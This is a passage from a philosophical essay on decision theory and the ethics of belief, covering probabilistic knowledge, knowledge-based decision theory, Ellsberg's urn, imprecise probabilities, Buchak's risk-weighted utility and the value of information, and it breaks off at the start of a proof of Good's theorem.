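Hawthorne and Stanley point out that someone who believed it *would* rain might cancel the walk. In their view, the walker acts on the *probability* of rain given everything the walker knows, rather than on a weak prediction of rain. This probability is a proper reason as long as the walker knows what it is. The walker has to know that rain is likely enough to make the umbrella worth carrying, not just that there is some chance of rain. With the values in the table, the walker must know that the chance is more than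 about 14%. If it were more than about 71%, staying at home would be better.

They treat a driver at a fork in the road in the same way. The driver has no phone or map and thinks the restaurant is probably on the left. Turning left is rational, but the driver's reason should be that the restaurant is *probably* on the left, not that it is on the left.

Cresto (2010), in *On Reasons and Epistemic Rationality*, objects to the demand that people know a probability claim before they use it as a reason. In Cresto's formulation, the walker has to know that the probability of rain, given everything they know, is some number *r*. Few walkers know anything so exact. But this walker doesn't need an exact number, since any figure between 14% and 71% favors the umbrella. Hawthorne and Stanley can therefore require only that the walker know roughly what range the probability falls in.

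Someone in a hurry may not have time to learn even a rough range for the probability. Hawthorne and Stanley consider a walker who rushes out with an umbrella before coming to know how likely rain is. They say the walker breaks the norm for an understandable reason, like someone with inconsistent beliefs who is too busy fighting off an ax murderer to sort them out. The comparison isn't convincing, because the inconsistent beliefs may have nothing to do with the fight, while the walker's supposed mistake is in the reason for taking the umbrella. It is also hard to see what the walker should have done instead, since leaving the umbrella behind would have needed a reason too.

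They have a better answer in their reply to the objection that animals and small children can act sensibly under uncertainty without having the concept of chance. Whenever a probability is a proper reason, the known facts that determine it are proper reasons too. The driver can turn left because three out of five passers-by pointed that way. The hurried walker can take the umbrella because the sky is dark, and may know that it is dark without ever having thought about percentages.

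This answers Schiffer's case, but if the dark sky can be the walker's reason, the walker doesn't need to believe that taking the umbrella is a good bet.

### Credences that count as knowledge

Sarah Moss answers Schiffer more radically, by arguing that the walker's credence can itself be knowledge. As Smartt (2019) explains in *From Outside of Ethics*, a review of Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she thinks someone with a 0.4 credence in rain *fully* believes that rain is 0.4 likely. This is a more complex claim than the one the usual view says the person *partly* believes, that it will rain.

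To believe that rain is 0.4 likely is just to have a 0.4 credence in rain. It isn't a belief about how often it rains or about what the evidence supports. Moss represents what the walker believes as a set of *probability spaces*. Each space consists of some possibilities, the propositions about them, and a function that gives every proposition a probability. The content of the walker's credence is the set of all spaces in which rain has a probability of 0.4.

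One argument for this view is that it explains disagreement. If you are 60% confident that Amy is in Amsterdam and someone else is 20% confident, the two of you seem to disagree, even if neither of you fully believes that she is there or that she isn't. Moss can explain this by saying that you believe incompatible things.

Another argument is that a credence, like a belief, can be right by luck. In one example, Alice takes part in a psychology study and receives an injection of adrenaline without knowing what it is. She meets her friend Bert, notices her fluttering nerves and concludes that she probably finds him attractive. She probably does, but the drug caused the fluttering. Her credence seems justified, but it isn't knowledge.

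This distinction may affect what people can do. In *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, MacFarlane (2019) describes one of the cases to which Moss applies her account. The organizers of a rodeo know that 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. They are justified in being 60% confident that Elwood, an arbitrary spectator, climbed it, and a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems wrong to hold Elwood liable. Moss says the organizers don't *know* that he is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

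In *Do We Really Need a Knowledge-Based Decision Theory?*, Fassio and Gao discuss a similar case from Lara Buchak. Someone has stolen your phone, and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. Your only evidence is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. It seems wrong to blame Jake, even if the statistics made it 99% likely that he did it.

These cases suggest a limit to the second premise of the central argument. A justified belief about the odds may be enough for choosing a drug or carrying an umbrella, but not for blaming someone or holding them liable. The badness of mistaken blame wouldn't fully explain this difference, since people often blame others on evidence, such as an eyewitness report, that leaves more than a 1% chance of error.

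The main difficulty for Moss is that knowledge has to be true. Suppose you have tossed a fair coin but haven't looked at it. According to Moss, you can know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. When you look, you will become certain that it landed heads or certain that it landed tails, and you would naturally say that you will then know. But MacFarlane points out that you can't consistently claim to know now and also say that you will know later, because if it is true that heads is 50% likely, what you believe after you look will be false.

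Smartt makes a related objection. On Moss's view, two friends can both know that Amy is 60% likely to be in Amsterdam. If a wizard makes one of them omniscient, she should deny that the other knows this, because she now knows where Amy is. It follows that people can know things they wouldn't know if they were omniscient.

This is a problem if knowledge is what justifies acting on a credence. A colleague who knows that B is John's cure must deny that Jill knows B is 50% likely to cure him. The colleague must then say that Jill lacks a proper reason for prescribing A, although she has made no mistake. Moss can say that Jill's credence is justified even though the colleague regards it as false. But then Jill acted well because her credence was justified, not because it was knowledge.

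MacFarlane doubts that Moss can say even this. From the colleague's point of view, people with less information keep forming false credences, so it is hard to see how the colleague could think they form credences in a good way. MacFarlane prefers to say that the truth of a probability claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it, as he and Kolodny say about "ought".

MacFarlane also questions how Moss rules out luck. Many philosophers think that if you know something, you couldn't easily have been wrong. But the coin could easily have landed tails, and then it seems false that it was 50% likely to have landed heads. Moss replies that the claim is false if you describe the situation as one where the coin landed tails, but true if you describe it as one where you tossed the coin slightly harder. MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much to the skeptic, because a lottery player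 doesn't stop knowing that their ticket probably lost when someone describes how it could have won. He suggests that Moss find a different way to rule out luck for credences.

### When a belief about the bet does some work

Standard decision theory doesn't require any belief about which option is the best bet. Jill's credences and values already favor A, and she could prescribe it without thinking "A is the best bet". Drivers likewise slow down at blind bends without thinking that slowing down is the best bet. So justified action doesn't always require such a belief.

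One reply is that an expected utility calculation ranks Jill's options but doesn't explain her choice. Hawthorne and Stanley note that people can do what they ought to do for the wrong reasons. Suppose the evidence makes some event 50% likely, and that probability favors signing one contract over another. If you don't know that the event is 50% likely, the probability is still *a* reason to sign the first contract, but it can't be *your* reason for signing it.

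In *A Plea for Falsehoods*, Comesaña likewise distinguishes having good grounds from using them, for actions as well as beliefs. So Jill has to respond properly to her evidence, but properly formed credences could still lead her to prescribe A without a belief about the bet.

The belief is more important when someone no longer has the relevant credences, or never had them. Suppose Jill compared the treatments for John's complaint a year ago, concluded that A was the best bet, and has since forgotten the figures. Her current credences about the risks of B and C are too vague to rank the drugs. She can still use her conclusion to plan, by ordering a supply of A and booking follow-up appointments. If she is justified in doing so, it is because she justifiably believes that A is the best bet.

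Advice works similarly. If Jill tells a nurse that drug A is the best bet, the nurse can act on this without having seen any of the trials. The nurse's choice then depends on a judgement about which drug is the best bet. This is true even if a decision theorist represents the nurse as having a high credence that Jill is right, instead of a full belief, because that credence is also about which drug is the best bet.

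The belief also matters when Jill has to explain her choice. If John asks why he can't have a complete cure, she can tell him that A has better prospects than a gamble between a cure and a poison. Her credences alone might have led her to choose A, but John can't assess that choice until she states her reasons. A colleague could then point out a mistake, and she could withdraw the claim.

So someone who has the evidence and weighs it well does not need a belief about the bet, but someone relying on memory or on another person's work may need one.

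### What goes into a decision table

Decision theory also depends on ordinary beliefs in a less obvious way. The calculation for Jill assumed that A would relieve John's complaint and that one of B and C would cure him, and it left out the possibility that the pharmacy had mislabeled all three bottles. Weatherson (2012), in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests*, asks what entitles someone to set up a decision this way.

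In his example, a professor describes two bets to her students. One loses $200 or wins $1,000, and the other loses $100 or wins $1,500 in the same circumstances. The second bet is obviously better, but two students disagree. One suspects that people are less likely to pay out winnings above $1,000. The other imagines a vengeful God who is about to end the world and send everyone who takes the second bet to hell.

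The professor can dismiss these worries if the decision maker *knows* that the bets will pay out and that no such God is about to intervene. Weatherson concludes that one may write something in a decision table if and only if the decision maker knows it is true, and may leave out a possibility if and only if the decision maker knows it won't happen.

A second example shows why it isn't enough for a prediction to be true. Alice is at a casino with a token worth $1,000, which she can bet on number 28 at roulette or keep in her pocket. Number 28 is about to come up, so it is true that she will win $1,000 if she bets and nothing if she doesn't. That description makes the choice look easy, but Alice doesn't know that 28 will come up, and her chance of winning is only 1 in 38. The expected value of the bet is (1/38) × $1,000 − (37/38) × $1,000, a loss of about $947.

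Weatherson adds that the bet would still be irrational if Alice believed, irrationally, that 28 would come up. This rules out mere belief as the standard, but not justified belief, since Alice would have no justification to think 28 would win. He admits that it is hard to find a clear counterexample to the view that justified true belief is enough, and he prefers knowledge mainly because it is a more natural category. He also rejects certainty, because people are certain of so little that decision theory would hardly ever apply to them.

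A low probability isn't enough to justify leaving a possibility out of the decision table, whatever the right standard is. Littlejohn and Dutant compare a lottery ticket with a newspaper report that Arsenal lost in *Knowledge and Prizes*. The newspaper is more likely to be wrong than the ticket is to win, but it seems rational to believe outright that Arsenal lost and not that the ticket lost. A newspaper reader can usually leave out the chance of a misprint, but a lottery player has to include the small chance of winning.

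### Building decision theory on knowledge

If knowledge determines what goes into the table, it might also determine the probabilities. Fassio and Gao define *knowledge-based decision theory* as the view that people should maximize expected value using the probability of each possibility given everything they know. On this view, anything a person knows has a probability of 1. Hawthorne and Stanley, Weatherson, Moss and Moritz Schulz hold versions of it.

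Fassio and Gao argue that the theory often can't guide people. Suppose you want a chocolate bar and remember seeing one in the kitchen and one in the living room. As far as you can tell, each is 99% likely to still be there. The living room is slightly closer, so it is sensible to go there. But your partner has eaten the bar in the living room. The kitchen bar is still there, and you know it is, so on this theory the probability that it is there is 1. You don't know that there is a bar in the living room, so the probability of that is only 99%. If a bar is worth 101 and the longer walk to the kitchen subtracts 1, going to the kitchen is worth 100 and going to the living room is worth 0.99 × 101 = 99.99. So according to the theory, you should go to the kitchen, though nothing you are aware of favors it.

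Defenders of the theory reply that no theory can guide people perfectly, since people can be wrong even about their own beliefs. Fassio and Gao answer that such mistakes are much less common than mistakes about what one knows, which seems right.

In another of their cases, Grace is searching for her keys, which are in plain view on an otherwise empty table. She looks straight at them but forms no new belief and goes on searching. Her search is rational according to the theory, since she doesn't know the keys are there. Fassio and Gao find this implausible but admit that intuitions differ. One could instead calculate the probabilities from what Grace is *in a position* to know. But as with the two reports that Jill has no time to read together, the facts within someone's reach might support different probabilities, in which case the proposal would give no single answer.

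Their version of the miners case is the most important for the central argument. Like Smith's case against perspectivists, it involves people who can't work out what their information shows. The rescuers know facts that make it 99% likely that the miners are in shaft A, but they have no time to work this out. A reliable source has told them only that their information makes it highly probable that the miners are in one particular shaft, without saying which. Given the facts they know, blocking A saves 9.9 miners on average and leaving both shafts open saves nine. But the rescuers can't tell which shaft to block, so they should leave both open.

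If the best bet depends on everything the rescuers know, they are justified in leaving both shafts open while knowing that this isn't the best bet. So they can't be justified by a belief that it is. They can still justifiably believe that it is a *good* bet, because it is certain to save nine miners out of ten. This supports treating the judgement that an option is a good bet as a ground for action, even when people can't tell which option is the best bet.

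Fassio and Gao also argue that knowledge-based decision theory loses some of the evidence that made knowledge look important for action. Naoko has one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $4,000 prize, so her ticket is worth 40 cents. Many people would say that she shouldn't sell it for 50 cents, because she doesn't know that it will lose. But according to the theory, she should sell. This objection isn't very strong, because selling at that price is reasonable if money is all that matters, and the theory still explains why she shouldn't sell it for a cent.

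### Rational decisions with false premises

Comesaña agrees with Weatherson that outright beliefs determine which possibilities go into the table, but argues that these beliefs only have to be rational. His argument is short:

1. If someone rationally acts on a belief, it is rational for them to have that belief.
2. People can rationally act on false beliefs.
3. So there are false beliefs that it is rational to have.

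In his main example, you want to meet a friend who has told you that he will be at the movies if it rains and at the park if it doesn't. The chance of rain is 90%. Meeting him is worth 9 in either place, being alone at the park is worth 8, and being alone at the movies is worth 1. If you take your friend at his word, there are only two possibilities, so the park is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1 and the movies are worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. You go to the movies. It rains, but your friend goes to the park.

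Comesaña thinks you acted rationally, even though you relied on a false belief. According to knowledge-based decision theory, you didn't know that your friend would keep his word, so you should have considered that he might not. If he was 99% likely to keep it, going to the movies still has the higher expected utility, 8.136 compared with 8.108 for the park. If he was 90% likely to keep it, the park has the higher expected utility, 8.18 compared with 7.56. In that case, whether you should go to the movies depends on whether you know that he will keep his word, and you can't tell that you don't know this.

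Defenders of the theory could say that you have an excuse for going to the movies. Comesaña replies that this answers only half of the objection, because the theory also implies that going to the park would have been rational. Someone who went to the park would have to explain why they were ignoring an honest friend they had no reason to doubt.

This is a good argument that a decision based on a false premise can still be rational, but the example also shows the risk of treating a premise as certain. With these values, the movies are the better choice only if your friend's statement is more than about 98.6% likely to be true. If you could see that it was only 90% likely, you would be wrong to leave his possible change of plan out of the table, even if he then kept his word. Comesaña agrees that beliefs inferred from other evidence should get only the credence which that evidence supports.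 He allows full certainty only for beliefs that one doesn't infer, such as some beliefs based on perception.

### Which theories accept a separate ground

Comesaña's view fits the central argument well. If people can rationally act on false premises, they should be able to act on a justified but false belief about which option is the best bet. Gerken's view, that people need enough warrant for the situation, implies the same. Zimmerman's view gives more limited support, because it depends on whether A is the best bet on the evidence, whether or not Jill believes it is.

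Standard decision theory also recommends drug A, but on that theory Jill's credences and values justify the choice. A defender of the theory can therefore accept that she needs no belief about which drug is objectively best and still deny that her belief that drug A is a good bet is a separate ground for choosing it. Most objectivists also deny that this belief is a separate ground, because they think what Jill ought to do depends on all the facts.

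Hawthorne and Stanley reduce the separate ground to knowledge of the odds, and Moss reduces it to credences that are themselves knowledge. Both can say that Jill is justified in prescribing A even if she doesn't believe it is the best drug. Both disagree with Comesaña and Gerken about false beliefs, such as Jill's belief that the tablet was a better bet than the injection. On Hawthorne and Stanley's view, Jill has at most an excuse for acting on that belief.

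The difference is smaller than it looks. A nurse who had never seen Jill's file could give the tablet because the nurse knew a reliable colleague had recommended it. Given everything the nurse knew, the tablet would probably be the better treatment. Hawthorne and Stanley could then accept the nurse's choice without appealing to a false belief. They can't accept Jill's choice on the same grounds, because she also knows the trial data.

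## When the probabilities or the decision rule are in doubt

When Jill's colleague used 2% instead of 20%, the correct figure was in the file. Often, though, the evidence is too limited to support any figure. Even when the probabilities are known, philosophers disagree about whether expected utility is the right way to combine them with values. Either kind of doubt could undermine a judgement that an option is a good bet.

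### How well supported a probability is

If you have counted 50 red and 50 black balls in an urn, you know the chance of drawing red is 50%. If you have seen only two balls from another urn, one of each color, 50% is still a natural estimate, but a few more draws could easily change it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the *weight* of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its *balance*, which is how strongly it favors one answer. The evidence about the two urns is equally balanced, but you have far more of it about the first.

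Sometimes no single figure seems justified. The same entry gives the example of how confident one should be that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 75% seems reasonable, it is hard to say what would be wrong with 74.97%. Personal decisions can also raise this problem. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a graduate thinking about medical school who can't put exact numbers on her chances of succeeding or on how much she would like being a doctor.

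Doubt about the probabilities often makes no difference to which option is the best bet. The earlier calculation for John's skin complaint gave drugs B and C a 50% chance each of being the cure. Drug A is the best bet as long as B's chance is between about 2% and 98%, so Jill doesn't need to justify the figure of 50%.

The choice between the injection and the tablet is more sensitive. The injection is worth 6, and the tablet is worth 10 − 50*r*, where *r* is the risk of a severe reaction, so the tablet is the better bet only if the risk is below 8%. Suppose Jill has no trial data, only a few case reports that fit any risk from 2% to 20%. The tablet could then be worth anything from 0 to 9, so her evidence does not settle which treatment is the better bet.

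### Ellsberg's urn

Jill could settle on one figure anyway, such as 11%, the middle of the range. This would make the tablet worth 4.5, so she would give the injection. But Ellsberg (1961) used a simple example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* to show that many thoughtful people don't choose as if they had settled on a single figure.

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. You will draw one ball at random. You first choose between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4:

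| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2. Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 3. Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 4. Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. In each case they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 30 in 90 for bet 1 and 60 in 90 for bet 4.

No probabilities fit both preferences. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, black and yellow, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Someone who maximizes expected utility and prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must think that *r* > *b*. If they also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*. Red would have to be both more and less likely than black. Changing the size of the prize doesn't remove the contradiction.

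Ellsberg found that many people kept these preferences after thinking about the conflict. One was Leonard Savage, whose axioms the preferences violate. Others, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, followed the axioms and, when in doubt, tended to treat black and yellow as equally likely, which makes bets 1 and 2 equally good.

Ellsberg concluded that people care about something besides how good the results are and how likely they seem. He called it *ambiguity* and said that it depends on how much information people have, how reliable that information is and whether it conflicts. Someone might combine every hint about the urn into a single estimate and still wonder how much to trust it.

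The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a less radical explanation, suggested by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people treat the urn as they would a bet offered by a stranger, who may know something they don't. If you suspect that someone has filled the urn to make you lose, black is unlikely when you bet on it and likely when you bet against it. You could then have exact probabilities and still make the common choices. But this would not explain why someone who was sure that nobody had rigged the urn would prefer known chances.

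### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Another way to make sense of the choices is to represent a person's state of mind by a *set* of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact credences. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, but their probabilities for black range from 0 to 2/3, and each gives yellow the remainder.

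The committee still needs a way to decide. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*, Weirich examines a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. The committee calculates each option's expected utility according to every member, then chooses the option whose *lowest* figure is highest. This rule favors the common choice in both pairs of bets. If dollars measure utility, the bet on red is worth $33.33 according to everyone, while the bet on black is worth between $0 and $66.67. The lowest figures are $33.33 and $0, so the rule favors red. Black or yellow is worth $66.67 according to everyone, while red or yellow is worth between $33.33 and $100, so the rule favors black or yellow.

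The rule ranks options by their worst *expectation*, not their worst possible result. Each of the four bets might pay nothing, so someone who compared only their worst results would be indifferent between them. If people know the chances, the committee has one member and the rule is the same as maximizing expected utility. If they know nothing about the chances, it is the same as choosing the option whose worst result is best.

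If Jill applies this rule to the case reports, she gives the injection, because the tablet's lowest expected value is 0. The rule's main drawback is its extreme caution. Jill would still give the injection if it were worth only 1, even though the tablet would then be the better bet unless the risk was above 18%, and its expected value might be 9. This is because the rule depends only on the most pessimistic member of the committee.

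Gärdenfors and Sahlin soften the rule by letting people leave out probabilities that have too little evidence behind them. If Jill leaves out any risk above 15%, the tablet's lowest value rises to 2.5 and it beats an injection worth 1. But the result depends heavily on the cutoff she chooses, and Weirich notes that in their theory the cutoff depends on how willing she is to risk excluding the correct probability.

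The rule can also make free information look harmful. Suppose you are about to toss a fair coin and can either bet on heads, which pays 100, or take a sure 40. The bet has an expected value of 50, so you prefer it. You have no idea whether some other claim, X, is true, so you allow it every probability from 0 to 1. After the toss but before you choose, a friend will tell you whether exactly one of "heads" and X is true.

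If your friend says that they match, your credence in heads should equal your credence in X. If your friend says that they don't match, it should equal your credence that X is false. In both cases that credence could be anything, a widening of the range that philosophers call *dilation*. The bet's lowest expected value therefore drops to 0, and you take the 40. You can predict this, so you would pay up to 10 *not* to hear from your friend. The worst-case rule gives this strange result even though each member of the committee has responded sensibly to the news.

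### Choosing one credence to act on

I. J. Good proposed a much more permissive rule, which Weirich defends. Under this rule, an option is rational if it maximizes expected utility according to at least one member of the committee. If the risk could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, Jill may give either treatment.

This avoids the extreme caution of the worst-case rule but causes problems when people make several choices in a row. In a version of a case from Adam Elga in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. The second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems irrational.

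Let *p* be the probability of heads. The first bet is worth 15 − 25*p*, so refusing it makes sense only if *p* is at least 0.6. The second is worth 25*p* − 10, so refusing it makes sense only if *p* is at most 0.4. No single credence justifies both refusals, but each refusal makes sense to some member of the committee. If you apply Good's rule to each bet separately, you may therefore refuse both. Elga concluded that rational people must have exact credences. He later acknowledged that some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets, although critics say these rules give implausible results in other cases.

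Sarah Moss, who also argues that credences can be knowledge, appeals to the chooser's state of mind instead of a special decision rule. She compares having indeterminate credences to facing a moral dilemma. Someone torn between two duties may have to side with one in order to act, without deciding that the other doesn't matter. Similarly, someone with indeterminate credences can *identify* with one precise credence and act on it. If you identify with 0.7 for heads throughout, you should refuse the first bet and accept the second. If you really change your mind between the bets, you might reasonably refuse both. This helps explain why people have conflicting intuitions about Elga's case.

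Moss says little about what identifying with a credence involves. It might be like a builder's decision to assume a certain load when designing a bridge. It can't just be believing that the credence is correct, since the evidence doesn't support that. Jill would choose the tablet if she acted on a 5% risk and the injection if she acted on a 10% risk. Her evidence permits both choices, but it doesn't justify believing that either is the best bet.

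### Being cautious about known chances

People can also be cautious when they know the chances exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists aversion to risk and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory. Suppose you can choose between an even chance of 100 or 0 units of utility and a sure 40. The gamble's expected utility is 50, so under the theory you should take it, but many people would rather have the sure 40.

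If the prizes were dollars, you might prefer the 40 because the first 40 dollars are worth more to you than the next 60. But here the numbers are utilities, which already account for that. Buchak's *Risk and rationality* (2013) argues that people can still reasonably prefer the 40, because expected utility theory is too narrow and people may give extra weight to the worst or the best case.

Her alternative is *risk-weighted expected utility*. It adds a *risk function*, *r*, which represents how much a given chance of doing better matters to someone. For a gamble with a worse result *w* and a better result *b*, which has probability *p*:

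REU = *w* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *w*)

You start with what the gamble is certain to give you and add the possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*). If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility, and the gamble is worth 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², it is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, less than the sure 40. Someone with this second risk function still believes that the chance of winning is 50%, but an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter as much to them as a certain one.

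The main reply is that expected utility can allow for caution if one describes the results fully. Weirich counts the risk a person runs as part of each result. If running the risk in this gamble has a utility of −15, the possible results are worth 85 and −15, and the expected utility is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × (−15) = 35, so the sure 40 is better. Weirich explains the common choices in Ellsberg's urn in the same way, since betting on unknown chances involves an additional risk.

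This works well for people who hate running risks. But it could make almost any choice maximize expected utility unless we have an independent way to tell how bad the risk is. It also seems to misdescribe someone who doesn't mind the risk itself but cares more about what they are guaranteed than about an equally large improvement they might get.

Defenders of expected utility have a better objection, based on repeated choices. Suppose you face 100 independent gambles like this one. If you consider them one at a time using *p*², you turn them all down and get 4,000. Accepting them all would give you about a 97% chance of getting more. Buchak's formula, extended to gambles with many possible outcomes, values the whole package at about 4,718. So someone with this risk function should take the gambles together but not one by one. A follower of Buchak can answer that people should consider their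 choices together when they can, but then whether to take a single bet depends on what other bets the person expects to face.

### Whether one must justify the rule

If people had to justify every rule they relied on, nobody could justify any decision. Suppose Jill uses expected utility and another doctor uses Buchak's formula. To justify using one rule rather than the other, each would need a standard for comparing them, and that standard would be a further rule that needed a reason too.

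A similar regress arises because thinking takes time and effort. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, gives the example of David, who is buying a can of chickpeas. If one can's label is more faded than another's, that can is very slightly more likely to be old. Finding the can with the highest expected utility would take David more time and effort than the gain could justify. So he should take the effort of deliberating into account, but working out how much to deliberate also takes effort. As the economist John Conlisk pointed out, accounting for that effort creates another problem, and so on without end.

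Conlisk suggested that people can ignore the later problems because they are so convoluted. Weatherson objects that a problem that includes the effort of working out how much to deliberate may already be harder than the original choice, so it is arbitrary to stop there and assume that people can solve it. Other theorists give up on finding the optimal amount of thought and study how people actually decide. This is useful, but it doesn't show which ways of deciding are justified. Miles Kimball suggests that someone could spend an afternoon working out how carefully to shop and then follow the plan. Weatherson replies that there are better things to do with an afternoon, and that David is rational if he simply shops as he would have planned to.

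Weatherson's own solution is that people have to follow a good procedure, but don't have to work out that it is good. He argues that every theory of rationality must let people follow some rules without first consulting another rule. He also draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how to design a machine with limited time and computing power. The designer would give the machine good rules, but not necessarily the ability to reflect on them.

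Weatherson uses an example to show that limits on reasoning matter as much as limits on information. Someone will get a reward for correctly saying whether a complicated sentence is true by logic alone, and they can pay a small fee to have a computer check. The best option is to give the right answer without paying, and finding that answer takes only logic. But someone who can't work it out should pay the fee, just as Jill should prescribe drug A although she knows that one of the other drugs is better.

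This solution doesn't justify every habit that happens to give the right answer. The doctor who compared drugs by adding up the values of their results, without considering the probabilities, chose drug A by luck. Weatherson says it must be no accident that a person's rules lead to good choices, and thinks it helps to know when the rules don't work. David can ignore the tiny risk that an undamaged can of chickpeas has gone bad, because he can't easily check. But he should open a carton of eggs to look for cracks, because checking is easy and cracks are common enough to make it worthwhile.

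Like Jill with her millions of possible prescriptions, David can know that an option is a good bet without finding the best one. There is some evidence that people who always look for the best option end up less satisfied, but Weatherson notes that the effect seems to depend on how researchers identify these people.

Weatherson's answer ends the regress, but it can't settle the dispute between expected utility and Buchak's theory. The argument that expected utility is the better rule because it gives better results on average assumes that averages are what matter, which Buchak denies.

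### When reasonable rules disagree

The two theories often agree about Jill's patient. This table shows the tablet's value at different levels of risk, using *p*² as the risk function. Both theories value the injection at 6 because it is certain to be worth 6.

| Risk of a severe reaction | Tablet: expected utility | Tablet: risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 0.0 | −8.0 |

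If the risk is below about 4%, both theories favor the tablet, and if it is above 8%, both favor the injection. In either case, Jill can justifiably believe that one treatment is the best bet even if she has no view about which theory is right. Between those figures, she can't identify the best bet without choosing between the theories. But at 5%, the treatments are close on either theory, so she could justifiably believe that both are good bets. The patient's attitude to risk seems a better basis for choosing between them than Jill's opinion about decision theory.

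Sometimes only one option is a good bet under both theories. The sure 40 is a good bet whether the gamble is worth 50 or 25, but the gamble looks poor if it is worth only 25. Someone who can't decide between the theories therefore has a good reason to take the 40. The same reasoning would favor the gamble if the sure amount were 10, because both theories value the gamble at more than that.

### When the evidence supports no ranking

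Now suppose that Jill knows nothing about the risk of a reaction, so it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The tablet's expected value could then be anywhere from 10 to −40, and neither treatment is better according to every member of her committee. She still has a reason to prefer the injection, because it is at most 4 worse than the tablet, while the tablet could be 46 worse than the injection. If a good bet is an option that isn't much worse than any alternative on any probability the evidence allows, the injection is a good bet, even though she can't rank it against the tablet by expected utility. This standard gives a lot of weight to the largest possible loss, so it is not neutral.

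Even this standard doesn't help Jill choose between two new drugs if either might cure the patient or do great harm and nobody knows how likely these results are. She may have no preference between the drugs, but that doesn't mean she thinks they are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for telling the difference. If the drugs were equally good, a slight improvement to one, such as a better taste, would give her a reason to choose it. If she can't compare them, the improved drug may still be neither better nor worse than the other.

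This needn't leave people unable to decide, although critics say it would. Jill can still reject any option that every member of the committee considers worse than a particular alternative. If the first drug also comes in a nasty-tasting but otherwise identical version, she should reject that version. She may then pick either of the remaining drugs if she has to choose one.

Ordinary evidence also can't reduce total ignorance. If Jill's committee includes every probability from 0 to 1 that the first drug is safe, the range never narrows, because members who are certain stay certain and there are always others so close to certainty that the evidence hardly moves them. Some philosophers conclude that nobody should be in this state. If Jill rules out just the most extreme probabilities at the start, she can learn from experience. Until she does, she may be justified in picking one of the drugs,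 but not because she justifiably believes that it is a good bet.

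## When to act and when to ask, wait or defer

So far Jill has had to choose a drug on the evidence she already has. A real doctor could often order a blood test first, phone a colleague, or wait a week to see whether the rash clears up by itself. These are options too, so a drug can be the best bet among the treatments Jill could give today and still be a worse bet than testing, asking or waiting. If so, a justified belief that it is a better bet than the other drugs doesn't justify prescribing it now.

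### What a test is worth

The *value of information* is how much learning something before choosing improves the expected result. To calculate it for a test, Jill works out what she would do after each possible finding, averages the results, and subtracts the value of the best choice she could make without the test.

In John's case, drug A is worth 8, a full cure 10 and death −100. Suppose a blood test would show for certain which of B and C is the cure. Jill would then give John the cure instead of A, so the test is worth 10 − 8 = 2. She shouldn't order it if its drawbacks add up to more than that. If waiting for the result meant another week of itching for John, worth −3, she should prescribe A today.

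A test that is right 99% of the time is worth less. If it points to B, Jill should be 99% sure that B is the cure, which makes B worth 8.9, or 0.9 more than A. The same goes for C, so the test is worth 0.9. If the test is right only 90% of the time, the drug it points to is worth −1. Jill would prescribe A whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. She would still learn a lot from it, since her credence that B is the cure would move from 50% to either 90% or 10%, but it wouldn't change what she should do. The test has to be right more than about 98% of the time to be worth anything.

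The value of a test also depends on what else Jill can find out. Suppose she can run two different 90% tests whose errors are independent. They will agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they will be right in 81 cases out of 82. The drug they indicate is worth about 8.66, which is 0.66 more than A. If they disagree, she prescribes A. Together the tests are worth 0.82 × 0.66, or about 0.54, although each is worth nothing alone. So Jill shouldn't dismiss a test just because its result wouldn't change her mind by itself.

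### Good's theorem

None of these tests had a negative value before costs. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true in general for an agent who will use the evidence rationally. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Suppose you are considering a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything you know about the race. If a probability is just a relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base the bet on the second.

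Good's answer was that acting on more evidence never has a lower expected utility, provided that the evidence is free. Suppose an observation could have any of several findings, E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which will occur. For each act *a* and finding Eₖ, let *f*(*a*, *k*) be the part of *a*'s expected utility that comes from the cases where the finding is Eₖ. If the Hᵢ are the hypotheses that matter to the choice and *u*(*a*, Hᵢ) is the utility of doing *a* when Hᵢ is true, then *f*(*a*, *k*) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) × *u*(*a*, Hᵢ). The proof takes three steps:

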